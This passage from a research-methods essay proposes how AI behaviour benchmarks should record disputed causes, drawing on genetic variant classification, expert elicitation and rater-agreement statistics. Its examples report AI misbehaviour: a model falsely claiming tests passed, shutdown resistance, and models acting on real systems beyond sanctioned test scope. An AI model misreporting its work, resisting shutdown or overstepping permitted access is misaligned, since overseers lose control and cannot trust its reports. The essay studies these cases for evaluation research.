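| As much as a moderate item | 4.3 | 90% | On the border of likely pathogenic |
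| As much as a supporting item | 2.08 | 81% | Uncertain significance |
| Nothing | 1 | 67.5% | Uncertain significance |

Experiments on models can overlap in the same way. Deleting a remark from a prompt and suppressing the activations that represent it may be two versions of one test. When raters can't estimate the overlap, they can cap the experiments' combined weight. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* describes such a cap in genetics, where a variant's location and a computer prediction of its effect can together count for no more than one strong item of evidence.

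Two strong items in favor and one against give 67.5%, the same as a single strong item in favor. Readers therefore can't tell from the probability whether the evidence is thin or conflicting, so an entry needs to list the items behind it.

Many laboratories now add points instead of multiplying odds. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* gives evidence 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on its strength, with negative points for evidence that a variant is benign. A total of 10 or more means pathogenic, and 6 to 9 means likely pathogenic. Two strong items total 8 points, so a variant with only that evidence is classed as likely pathogenic rather than pathogenic. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* reports that only 299 of 6,606 variants, or 4.5%, changed class under the point system.

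Tavtigian and colleagues found the odds behind these points by searching for values that would reproduce the guidelines, not by measuring them. Their success shows that the committee's rules were nearly consistent with one another, not that strong evidence multiplies the odds by 18.7.

### How ClinVar displays disagreement

ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, collects classifications of gene variants from laboratories, researchers and expert panels. Its staff do not correct the submissions, and each one stays on the record under its submitter's name. If one laboratory calls a variant pathogenic and another calls it uncertain, ClinVar marks the classifications as conflicting and shows the count for each, as in "Pathogenic(1); Uncertain significance(1)". A difference between pathogenic and likely pathogenic does not count as a conflict.

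A benchmark could use the same format for the dispute over why newer models behaved better in tests like AISI's. It would list "improved training (1); awareness of being tested (1)" and link to each investigation.

ClinVar also gives each record up to four stars:

| Stars | Review behind the classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who explained their criteria and agree |
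| 1 | One submitter who explained its criteria, or several who disagree |
| 0 | No explanation of the criteria |

To earn one or two stars, submitters must also provide their evidence or a public contact. A verdict from an expert panel or guideline replaces the overall classification, but the other submissions remain visible.

The stars show how much review a record has had, not how strong its evidence is. An expert panel can give three stars to a verdict of "uncertain significance". A benchmark would therefore need both a review status and an evidence grade.

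The absence of a conflict can also be misleading. *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* examined 22,676 variants in genes related to epilepsy and found that 72.3% had been reported by only one laboratory. Some of them would probably have conflicting classifications if more laboratories had assessed them.

Other conflicts last only because nobody removes an outdated verdict. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* notes that first submitters very rarely change their classifications. *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar* describes a remedy in which reviewers flag a doubtful submission and give a reason. If the submitter doesn't update it within 60 days, it stays visible but no longer affects the overall classification.

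### How the conflicts ended

*Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) describes how four American laboratories tried to resolve their conflicting classifications of genetic variants. Of the 6,169 variants that at least two of them had classified, they disagreed on 724 (11.7%). They shared data on 242 of these, reassessed them and resolved 211 (87%).

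| Original conflict | Reassessed | Resolved as pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Resolved as uncertain | Resolved as benign or likely benign | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic against any other class | 116 | 23 | 68 | 1 | 24 |
| Uncertain against benign or likely benign | 126 | 0 | 21 | 98 | 7 |

When one laboratory had said a variant caused disease and another had not, laboratories withdrew that claim in three quarters of the resolved cases. They usually reclassified the variant as "uncertain", so they had agreed that the evidence was insufficient, not that the variant was harmless. The laboratories prioritized serious conflicts and certain genes, so the other 482 conflicts might have turned out differently.

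Harrison and colleagues also recorded the reasons for 100 of the resolved conflicts. In 36, an older classification needed updating to current criteria. In 33, one laboratory had private data that settled the matter. In another 17, the laboratories already agreed but had not updated ClinVar. Only 14 involved different uses of public data. So most of these conflicts were not strictly contested, because the laboratories had not weighed the same evidence by the same rules. The 31 unresolved conflicts were harder, and most involved laboratory experiments or data on how common a variant is.

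*BRCA1 Norway* measured the effect of reassessment separately from that of discussion. Hospitals disagreed on 38 of 126 variants in BRCA1, a gene that affects the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. After each laboratory reassessed its own verdicts, 18 disagreements remained, and online meetings reduced the number to 13. Benchmark organizers could likewise ask each team to reassess its verdict before the teams meet, since this takes less effort than a meeting and may settle much of the dispute.

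### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Medicine can draw on many similar cases. The 10% starting probability is close to the measured rate for certain types of variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* reports that ClinVar gained 45,174 variants in 24 genes between March 2022 and March 2024.

With so many records, geneticists can also check how accurate their labels are. Harrison and Rehm followed 36,808 "likely pathogenic" classifications for up to three and a half years. Laboratories changed 796 of them, 625 to pathogenic. The data implied that between 84% and more than 99% of "likely pathogenic" variants were truly pathogenic, depending on how the researchers treated variants that became uncertain. That range is roughly consistent with the label's 90% definition, but 98% of the classifications had not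 changed and the laboratories were judging their own work.

Natural model behaviors have no comparable record. Researchers have cataloged many of them but established the causes of very few, and we can infer little from a goblin habit about how often shutdown resistance comes from a survival drive. Without a base rate, the starting probability is largely a guess. The next table applies the genetic odds to three guesses.

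| Starting probability | After one strong item | After two independent strong items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

The value of 18.7 also has no basis when applied to experiments on models. Planted behaviors could help supply one. If, for illustration, a test supported the true cause in 75% of cases and a false one in 4%, a positive result would multiply the odds by 75/4, or about 19. But researchers would need many planted behaviors to measure a 4% error rate. AuditBench has only 14, and if each supplied one false explanation to test, a 4% rate would produce fewer than one error on average. The result also might not apply to natural behaviors.

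A BRCA1 variant can turn up in new families for decades, and each family may add evidence. But once a developer retires a model and withdraws access, outsiders can test only its successors, which gives indirect evidence about the retired model at best. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping old versions available to auditors.

While a model is still available, further experiments can make up for a poor starting guess. If the odds of 18.7 were right, a third independent item of strong evidence would raise the lowest figure in the last column from 78% to 98.5%.

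## Collecting expert judgments and reading their disagreement

Many disagreements between laboratories over gene variants ended when each laboratory reviewed its own judgment. Others were resolved only after discussion, and a few remained unresolved even then. These cases can't be distinguished if each expert votes only once per entry, so a benchmark should collect each expert's judgment more than once and keep every version.

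### A procedure for one entry

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a good starting point. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer alone again, and an analyst combines the second set. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it in trials for rare diseases, where there are too few patients to rely on data alone. The version below adapts it to disputed causes of model behavior and is untested.

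1. Write down the behavior, the candidate explanations and the definitions, with options for "several causes" and "none of these". Two experts who won't be raters check the wording.
2. Recruit raters from each rival camp, and some who have taken no public position. Note who declined and why.
3. Give every rater the same evidence file.
4. Ask each rater privately for a probability for each explanation, the reasons behind it, and the piece of evidence that mattered most.
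5. A few weeks later, ask raters to reread their own answers and correct them, still without seeing anyone else's.
6. Hold a discussion, led by someone with no stake in the answer.
7. Collect private probabilities and reasons again, with an explanation for every change.
8. Publish the answers from every round.

Jiang and colleagues warn that experts who are eager to take part may hold stronger opinions than those who aren't. Strong opinions are useful here as long as the experts don't all agree. Seniority is a poor way to choose experts, since an earlier study that Jiang and colleagues cite found that publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly.

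They also recommend a practice question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. A benchmark could use a planted behavior and hide its cause from the raters. The Cooke protocol, which *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods* describes, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. But a few practice questions can't reliably rank five experts, and skill with planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones.

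Raters have to give reasons because a number alone is hard to interpret. In Joshi and colleagues' study, for example, agreement among seven models on confidence scores was near chance. The discussion should not aim for consensus, because having the group talk until it agrees, as some other protocols do, would erase the disagreement that a contested entry is supposed to record. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA without seeking consensus and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

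There is some evidence that IDEA works. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. However, people who helped develop the protocol wrote the paper, and a replication gives a clear answer within a year or two, while a dispute about causes may never get one.

### Telling careless errors from real disagreement

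*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a second round of judgments to find labeling errors. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it.

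By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one error. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers dropped labels that the annotators who gave them no longer supported. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The remaining pairs still had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some of the disagreement was real.

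The error rate is probably higher than it would be for experts on ordinary questions, because the pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement. The annotators also saw one another's reasons before judging their own answers, so some may have been persuaded rather than noticing a mistake. The procedure above avoids this by having raters work alone when they reread their answers.

Suppose five raters judge why Model M falsely reports that tests passed. The table shows the probability each rater assigns to approval-seeking as the cause, rather than a habit of declaring success. The numbers are illustrative.

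| Rater | First answer | After rereading alone | After discussion | Reason given for the change, or for not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 75% | The pilot test with users who hoped for a failure was too small to matter much |
| B | 15% | 75% | 75% | Had mixed up the two explanations |
| C | 70% | 70% | 30% | Had overlooked the pilot test |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | The pilot test is the only result that separates the explanations |
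| E | 60% | 60% | 75% | None |

Rater B made a careless error, and rater C missed some evidence. A and D really disagree, because they know the same facts but weigh the pilot test differently. A larger version of that test might settle their disagreement. E may have given in to the group, so the analyst should ask E why the rating changed before counting the new one.

The average rose only from 49% to 55%, and three of the five raters favored approval-seeking both before and after. A benchmark that kept only these totals would have missed nearly all of the change in the raters' judgments.

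### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Agreement coefficients measure how consistently raters apply a set of labels across many entries. Suppose two raters label 50 entries as "established" or "contested":

| | Rater 2: established | Rater 2: contested |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: established | 20 | 5 |
| Rater 1: contested | 10 | 15 |

They agree on 35 of the 50, or 70%. But they would sometimes agree even if they labeled entries at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

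κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Rater 1 says "established" 50% of the time and rater 2 says it 60% of the time, so

C = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. With only 50 entries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 15% to 65%.

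Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>,

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if the labels of all the raters were pooled and drawn at random. Here the observed disagreement is 0.30 and the expected disagreement is 0.50, so alpha is also 0.40. Alpha is more convenient for a benchmark because it allows for any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales such as evidence grades.

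Both coefficients can mislead. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. The coefficients also drop when one label is much more common than the others. If two raters both called 45 of 50 entries contested and disagreed on the other five, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be about −0.05. A benchmark should therefore publish the table of counts along with the coefficient. Only the raters' individual answers show whether a particular entry is contested.

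### The Dawid-Skene model

If some raters are more accurate than others, it makes sense to give their votes more weight. In 1979 doctors' records of the same patient often conflicted, and nobody had the correct answers to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Their method has four steps:

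1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance from the share of votes for each label.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how common each label is and how often each rater gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' theorem:

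P(true label is k | votes) ∝ π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1k</sub> × θ<sub>2k</sub> × …,

where π<sub>k</sub> is how common label k is, and θ<sub>jk</sub> is the probability that rater j would vote as they did if k were true.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two raters vote for label 1 and one for label 2.

| | If label 1 is true | If label 2 is true |
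|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 1 votes for label 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 votes for label 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 votes for label 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of label 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though it won the vote. Label 1 is rare, and the two raters who chose it often do so by mistake.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to words with up to 25 raters per sentence and about a thousand sentences per word. A panel of three to five experts on model behavior is a much harder case, mainly because the model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. Experts who trained together, work for the same company or rely on the same report will often be wrong together. Suppose five experts are each right 80% of the time and vote 3 to 2 for an explanation that started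 at 50%. If they err independently, its probability is 80%. If the three who voted for it all relied on one blog post and amount to a single vote, its probability is 20%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The votes may not reveal the problem. With three raters and two labels, the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater, plus how common one of the labels is. The votes supply only seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to test the assumption that raters err independently. More raters make a test possible, but it can be unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to err together, with at least 500 patients in each simulation. Standard checks flagged the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and they flagged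 the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate how often the correlated tests detected the disease, because it treated their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. The model can include terms for the correlations, but Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that this can leave too little data for a unique answer.

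The labels for causes also change from one entry to the next, so an expert's record on shutdown resistance doesn't give an error rate for explanations of goblins. A benchmark with enough entries and raters could use the model for labels that recur, such as "established" and "contested".

The model is still better than trusting one senior expert. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence did less harm than treating a single imperfect test as the truth. But a small panel doesn't have to do either, since it can publish each expert's probabilities and reasons.

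### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many researchers who work on language now reject Dawid and Skene's view that disagreement is noise around one true answer. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) traces this change to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in how people interpret the same text. Uma and colleagues surveyed ways to learn from disagreement in 2021, and in 2022 Plank argued that researchers should preserve "human label variation" instead of removing it by vote.

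*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning With Disagreements competition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four readers rated the sarcasm of the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. Competitors had to predict either the share of readers who chose each rating or the rating each reader gave. The organizers replaced cross-entropy, their earlier score, with measures of the distance between predicted and actual shares, partly because cross-entropy had behaved in counterintuitive ways.

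Newer metrics follow the same idea. Pastor and Oostdijk compare predictions with all five votes on whether a tweet leaves part of its argument unstated. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, penalize mistakes more when raters were closer to unanimous. Their formula penalizes contradicting a 10-0 vote about seven times as heavily as contradicting a 6-4 vote. They reason that either answer is defensible when raters are almost evenly split.

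That reasoning suits causes less well than it suits sarcasm, which depends partly on how people hear it. Either the Nerdy reward helped to produce ChatGPT's goblins or it didn't, and experts' opinions wouldn't change how a model retrained without the reward behaved. If six out of ten experts are wrong about this, their agreement doesn't make the answer defensible.

So the older view seems right that a precise causal claim is usually either true or false. But the newer view is right that disagreement is informative, even about causes. It can show that raters are answering different questions, in which case the entry needs rewording. If they still disagree after the rewording, the evidence is too weak to convince everyone. A benchmark should therefore keep the disagreement, as proponents of the newer view advise, without treating every answer as equally correct.

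### Does a 60-40 vote mean a 60% probability?

A soft label of 60% on a causal explanation should mean that the explanation has a 60% chance of being true. The share of experts who vote for the explanation doesn't measure that chance, whereas a 60% label for sarcasm can mean that 60% of readers found the text sarcastic.

Suppose every expert is right 70% of the time and errs independently, and both explanations start out equally likely. A 6-4 vote then gives the winning explanation a probability of 84%, while a 60-40 vote among 100 such experts gives it odds of about 23 million to one. The confidence that a 60% vote justifies therefore depends on how many experts there are, how accurate they are and how often they err together.

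Shared errors make votes much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models to label sentence pairs and compared their labels with the majority label from 100 people. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous independent raters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

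A vote also discards how confident each expert is. Ten experts who each give an explanation a 60% chance will vote 10-0 for it. If six give it 95% and four give it 45%, the vote is only 6-4, but their average is higher, at 75%.

The procedure collects probabilities. The average from the final round is a reasonable soft label, but it should appear next to the individual answers, because two experts who disagree, at 90% and 10%, have the same average as two who are both unsure, at 50%.

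Even the average of the experts' judgments may be badly calibrated. Like an evidence grade, it needs to be checked against planted behaviors whose causes are hidden from the experts. Until then, it only summarizes their opinions.

### When the choice of adjudicators changes the answers

In many benchmarks, an expert settles disagreements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested how much the result depends on which expert decides. Annotators marked sections with factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, and GPT-5 also searched for errors. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all disputed, to two groups of adjudicators, one with medical training and one made up of fact-checkers who looked for published evidence.

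The groups agreed on 73% of the sections. Medical experts saw an error where fact-checkers saw none about twice as often as the reverse. Combining each group's decisions with the sections on which the annotators had already agreed produced a different answer key for scoring GPT-5.

| Answer key | Sections | Share of errors GPT-5 found | Share of GPT-5's reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
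| Annotators and medical experts | 1,730 | 71% | 90% |
| Annotators and fact-checkers | 1,688 | 80% | 90% |
| Unanimous annotators only | 1,339 | 83% | 2% |

GPT-5's output was the same each time. The last row understates how useful it was, because the annotators had unanimously marked only six sections as errors and had missed many that adjudicators later confirmed. The gap between 71% and 80% is harder to interpret. The two keys cover slightly different sections, because Cecil and Freedman left out those on which adjudicators from the same group disagreed. GPT-5 also had an advantage under both keys, since its reports helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments before giving their final answer.

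Agreement within each group was limited too. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they labeled so many sections as errors that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design cannot separate slips from true disagreement. Having the adjudicators reread their own decisions some weeks later would have helped.

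The same could easily happen in disputes about model behavior. A panel of interpretability researchers might accept evidence from a model's activations that a panel of behavioral researchers would reject. An entry should therefore state who decided and what kind of evidence they were asked to use, and should keep each group's verdicts separate.

### Language models as extra raters

Language models could fill out a small panel cheaply, but they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent raters a panel is worth:

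n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 raters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, found similar losses.

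| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they often made the same errors. Choosing models from different companies may not reduce this overlap. In *SynthAVE*, errors were more correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but did not necessarily improve its verdict. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent raters, yet its majority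 vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene model and votes weighted by accuracy, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent raters would have achieved.

None of these studies asked models about disputed causes. Models' errors could be even more correlated on such questions, because many models will have trained on the same published explanations. Human experts who have read those explanations have the same problem. For example, if five experts' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the five would provide less information than two independent raters.

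Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a model judged whether customer-service agents had done their job correctly. It gave the same verdict on a second try 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. It also passed at least 10 of 11 cases in which an agent had made a forbidden change to a customer's records.

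Models are more useful for finding things that people have missed. In the medical study, GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the 834 sections that went to adjudicators. A benchmark's designers could ask several models to suggest explanations and search for overlooked evidence before the raters receive their file. If the designers also collect the models' probabilities, they should list these probabilities separately from the experts' and check them against human answers. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found that models' probabilities matched the spread of human votes better than their single answers did. But when they used the models' output to estimate how opinion, hate speech and protests varied across sources, the probabilities consistently beat single answers only after correction with a sample of human labels.

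## Writing the entry and revising it when the explanation changes

When the raters finish, the benchmark's maintainers have a precise claim, a list of rival explanations, an evidence grade and several sets of probabilities. They still have to decide what to put in the answer key.

### Five ways to record a disputed cause

The table shows five ways to record why o3 resisted shutdown, using the illustrative probabilities worked out earlier.

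| Way of recording the cause | Entry for o3 | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence level | Unclear priority, 51% | Which rivals share the other 49% |
| A probability for each explanation | Unclear priority 51%, puzzle 21%, finishing habit 19%, rogue role 6%, survival 3% | How good the evidence is, and whether experts are split or merely unsure |
| A set of acceptable answers | Unclear priority, puzzle or finishing habit | The order within the set |
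| A "contested" mark | Contested | Which explanations the evidence has nearly ruled out |
| Exclusion | No entry | The whole case |

Listing a single explanation in the answer key works well when confidence in it is 95% and badly when it is 51%. If the key lists only "unclear priority", a method that names the finishing habit scores no higher than one that names survival, even though the finishing habit is about six times as probable.

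A set of acceptable answers avoids that problem but needs a cutoff. With a cutoff of 15%, the set for o3 contains three explanations. Raising the cutoff to 20% removes the finishing habit, so a method that gave that explanation becomes wrong because of a small change in the cutoff.

Excluding disputed cases is the most defensible of the five, because the benchmark then never penalizes a method for finding a true cause that the answer key missed. But the remaining cases are the ones whose causes were easiest to establish, and they may also be easier for auditing methods. A benchmark that excludes cases should at least report how many and why.

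Probabilities are the best thing to store, because readers can derive a single answer, a set or an exclusion rule from them, but can't recover the probabilities from any of those or from a "contested" mark. The benchmark also has to store the mark, because average probabilities don't show whether the experts are split.

### Separate fields for evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has long had to report findings on which evidence and opinion don't match. Its 2010 guidance note tells authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The note says readers should not interpret these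 levels as probabilities.

A benchmark should copy the two axes but not the combined level. "Medium confidence" could describe a well-tested claim that experts dispute or an untested claim that they all accept, and these need different work. The benchmark also measures agreement more directly. IPCC author teams judge agreement themselves, whereas the elicitation procedure in the previous section records each rater's view separately.

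When the evidence is strong but experts disagree, the entry keeps its high grade and is marked "contested". A dissenting rater can lower the grade only by identifying a flaw covered by the grading criteria, such as a biased measure. The entry should also quote the exact point on which the experts disagree. If they only mean different things by a word such as "belief", the claim needs rewording.

When the evidence is weak but experts agree, the entry keeps its low grade, gets no "contested" mark, and lists the test that nobody has run. The raters' probabilities can stay high, as they might for OpenAI's account of the goblins. Agreement on weak evidence deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because, as the IPCC note warns author teams, groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

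### A complete entry

The format below is a proposal that combines practices from the earlier sections, and no benchmark uses it. It is filled in for the invented Model M, and every number is illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry, version and date | M-014, version 2, October 12, 2026 |
| Behavior and rate | Says that every test passed when one had failed; 31% of 1,000 runs, counted by a script that checks the final message against the test log |
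| Setting | Coding tasks in which the user is counting on good news |
| Model version | Model M, version 2; outside testers still have access |
| Prompt claim | The user's remark raises the rate by at least 5 points. **Grade: high.** Deleting it cut the rate to 12%, and restoring it brought the rate back to 30% |
| Training claim | Grading the final message alone raised the rate. **Grade: low.** Three retrained pairs differed by 15 points on average, but the interval runs from −10 to 40, which costs two levels |
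| Internal mechanism | No claim, because nobody has looked |
| Disposition claim | The model reports whatever it expects the user to welcome. **Grade: very low.** A pilot with users who hoped for a failing test gave 8 false reports in 40 runs, an interval of about 10% to 35%; two levels off for imprecision and one for indirectness |
| Rivals to the disposition claim | A habit of declaring success; both causes together; none of these |
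| Raters' final probabilities for approval-seeking over habit | A 75%, B 75%, C 30%, D 20%, E 75%; average 55%, or 52% with E's first answer, since E gave no reason for changing |
| Soft label for the disposition | Approval-seeking 50%, habit 40%, both or neither 10% |
| Agreement | Unanimous on the prompt claim; contested on the disposition claim; not yet collected on the training claim |
| Interests | The developer did the retraining and registered the plan in advance; rater B used to work there |
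| What would change the verdict | 1,000 runs with users who hope for a failing test: a false-report rate well below 12% would favor approval-seeking, and 12% or more would favor the habit |
| Change from version 1 | Version 1 gave "wants approval" as the only cause; version 2 splits it into three claims |

Twelve percent is the dividing line because it is the model's rate when the user expresses no hope. If the model is seeking approval, the rate should fall below 12% when users want to hear about a failure. The pilot's interval includes both 12% and the original 31%, which is why raters A and D can weigh the pilot so differently.

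The interests field covers both financial and non-financial interests. A rater who has published one of the rival explanations has a stake in the dispute, and so does an organization whose own test went wrong. Readers can use the field to check whether the two sides are divided by employer, but declaring an interest doesn't automatically lower anyone's rating.

The field for what would change the verdict has to be filled in before new results arrive. Otherwise each side can decide afterward that it had expected them.

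### How Anthropic's explanation changed

The PyPI incident shows why entries need versions. Anthropic explained it, along with two similar incidents involving other models, three times in six weeks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) gave the first explanation, attributing the incidents mainly to the test setup. Every prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so when the model reached real systems, it took them for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". Such exercises often include realistic details, so these details would not have shown that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an unreleased research model, had stopped on its own after realizing that its target was real.

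The post was careful in places. It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and it said that going to such lengths was not ideal behavior, whatever Mythos 5 believed. It also promised an update if any details changed.

By August 31 the account had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still listed the setup as a contributor, because the prompts were wrong about internet access and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. It said Anthropic didn't yet know how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs, or whether motivated reasoning explained their failure to stop.

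In one of the experiments reported in the September 9 assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said it probably did for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions and had treated it as part of the simulation in 72%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it. But the original model ignored it in only 27% of its actions, so context seems to have changed how the model read the same evidence.

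The restart experiments tested whether this mattered. When researchers added signs of the real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. The model dropped its original plan only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

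Another test supports a different explanation, that the model kept going largely because it had already started. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum contributed to the biased reasoning. An entry should list momentum as a candidate explanation because it implies a different fix, such as repeating the limits throughout a long task.

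### One explanation becomes three

The new tests also showed differences between the three incidents. The research model's decision to stop, which had been reassuring in July, turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. But what the model wrote about its situation did affect whether it backed off. It always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement said the environment was simulated.

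Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the remaining incident, had recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice denying permission cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%.

So a false belief that the target was simulated explains little about Opus 4.7, may explain much about the research model, and is a doubtful explanation for Mythos 5. A benchmark that had recorded one cause for all three in July would have had to split the entry in September.

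### What remained uncertain in September

Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, but it disclosed a training decision that may have contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises designed to teach appropriate limits and one without them. It released the version without the exercises, which its employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a copy trained on a fuller set of exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for the released model. This retraining evidence starts at high under the criteria proposed earlier. But each condition had one training run, and the fuller set was not the set that Anthropic had left out, so the grade for the claim that the decision contributed falls to very low.

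The restarts have limits too. They kept the model's earlier steps in place, so some of the misbehavior may be the model continuing what it had begun. Language models simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer restarts and classified most of the results. The tools Anthropic used to read the model's internal state gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR, an independent evaluator, had agreed to conduct its own investigation.

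### AISI's test of whether beliefs mattered

A separate incident at AISI offers another test of the belief explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, notes that tasks with no apparent solution could not fully explain this behavior, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

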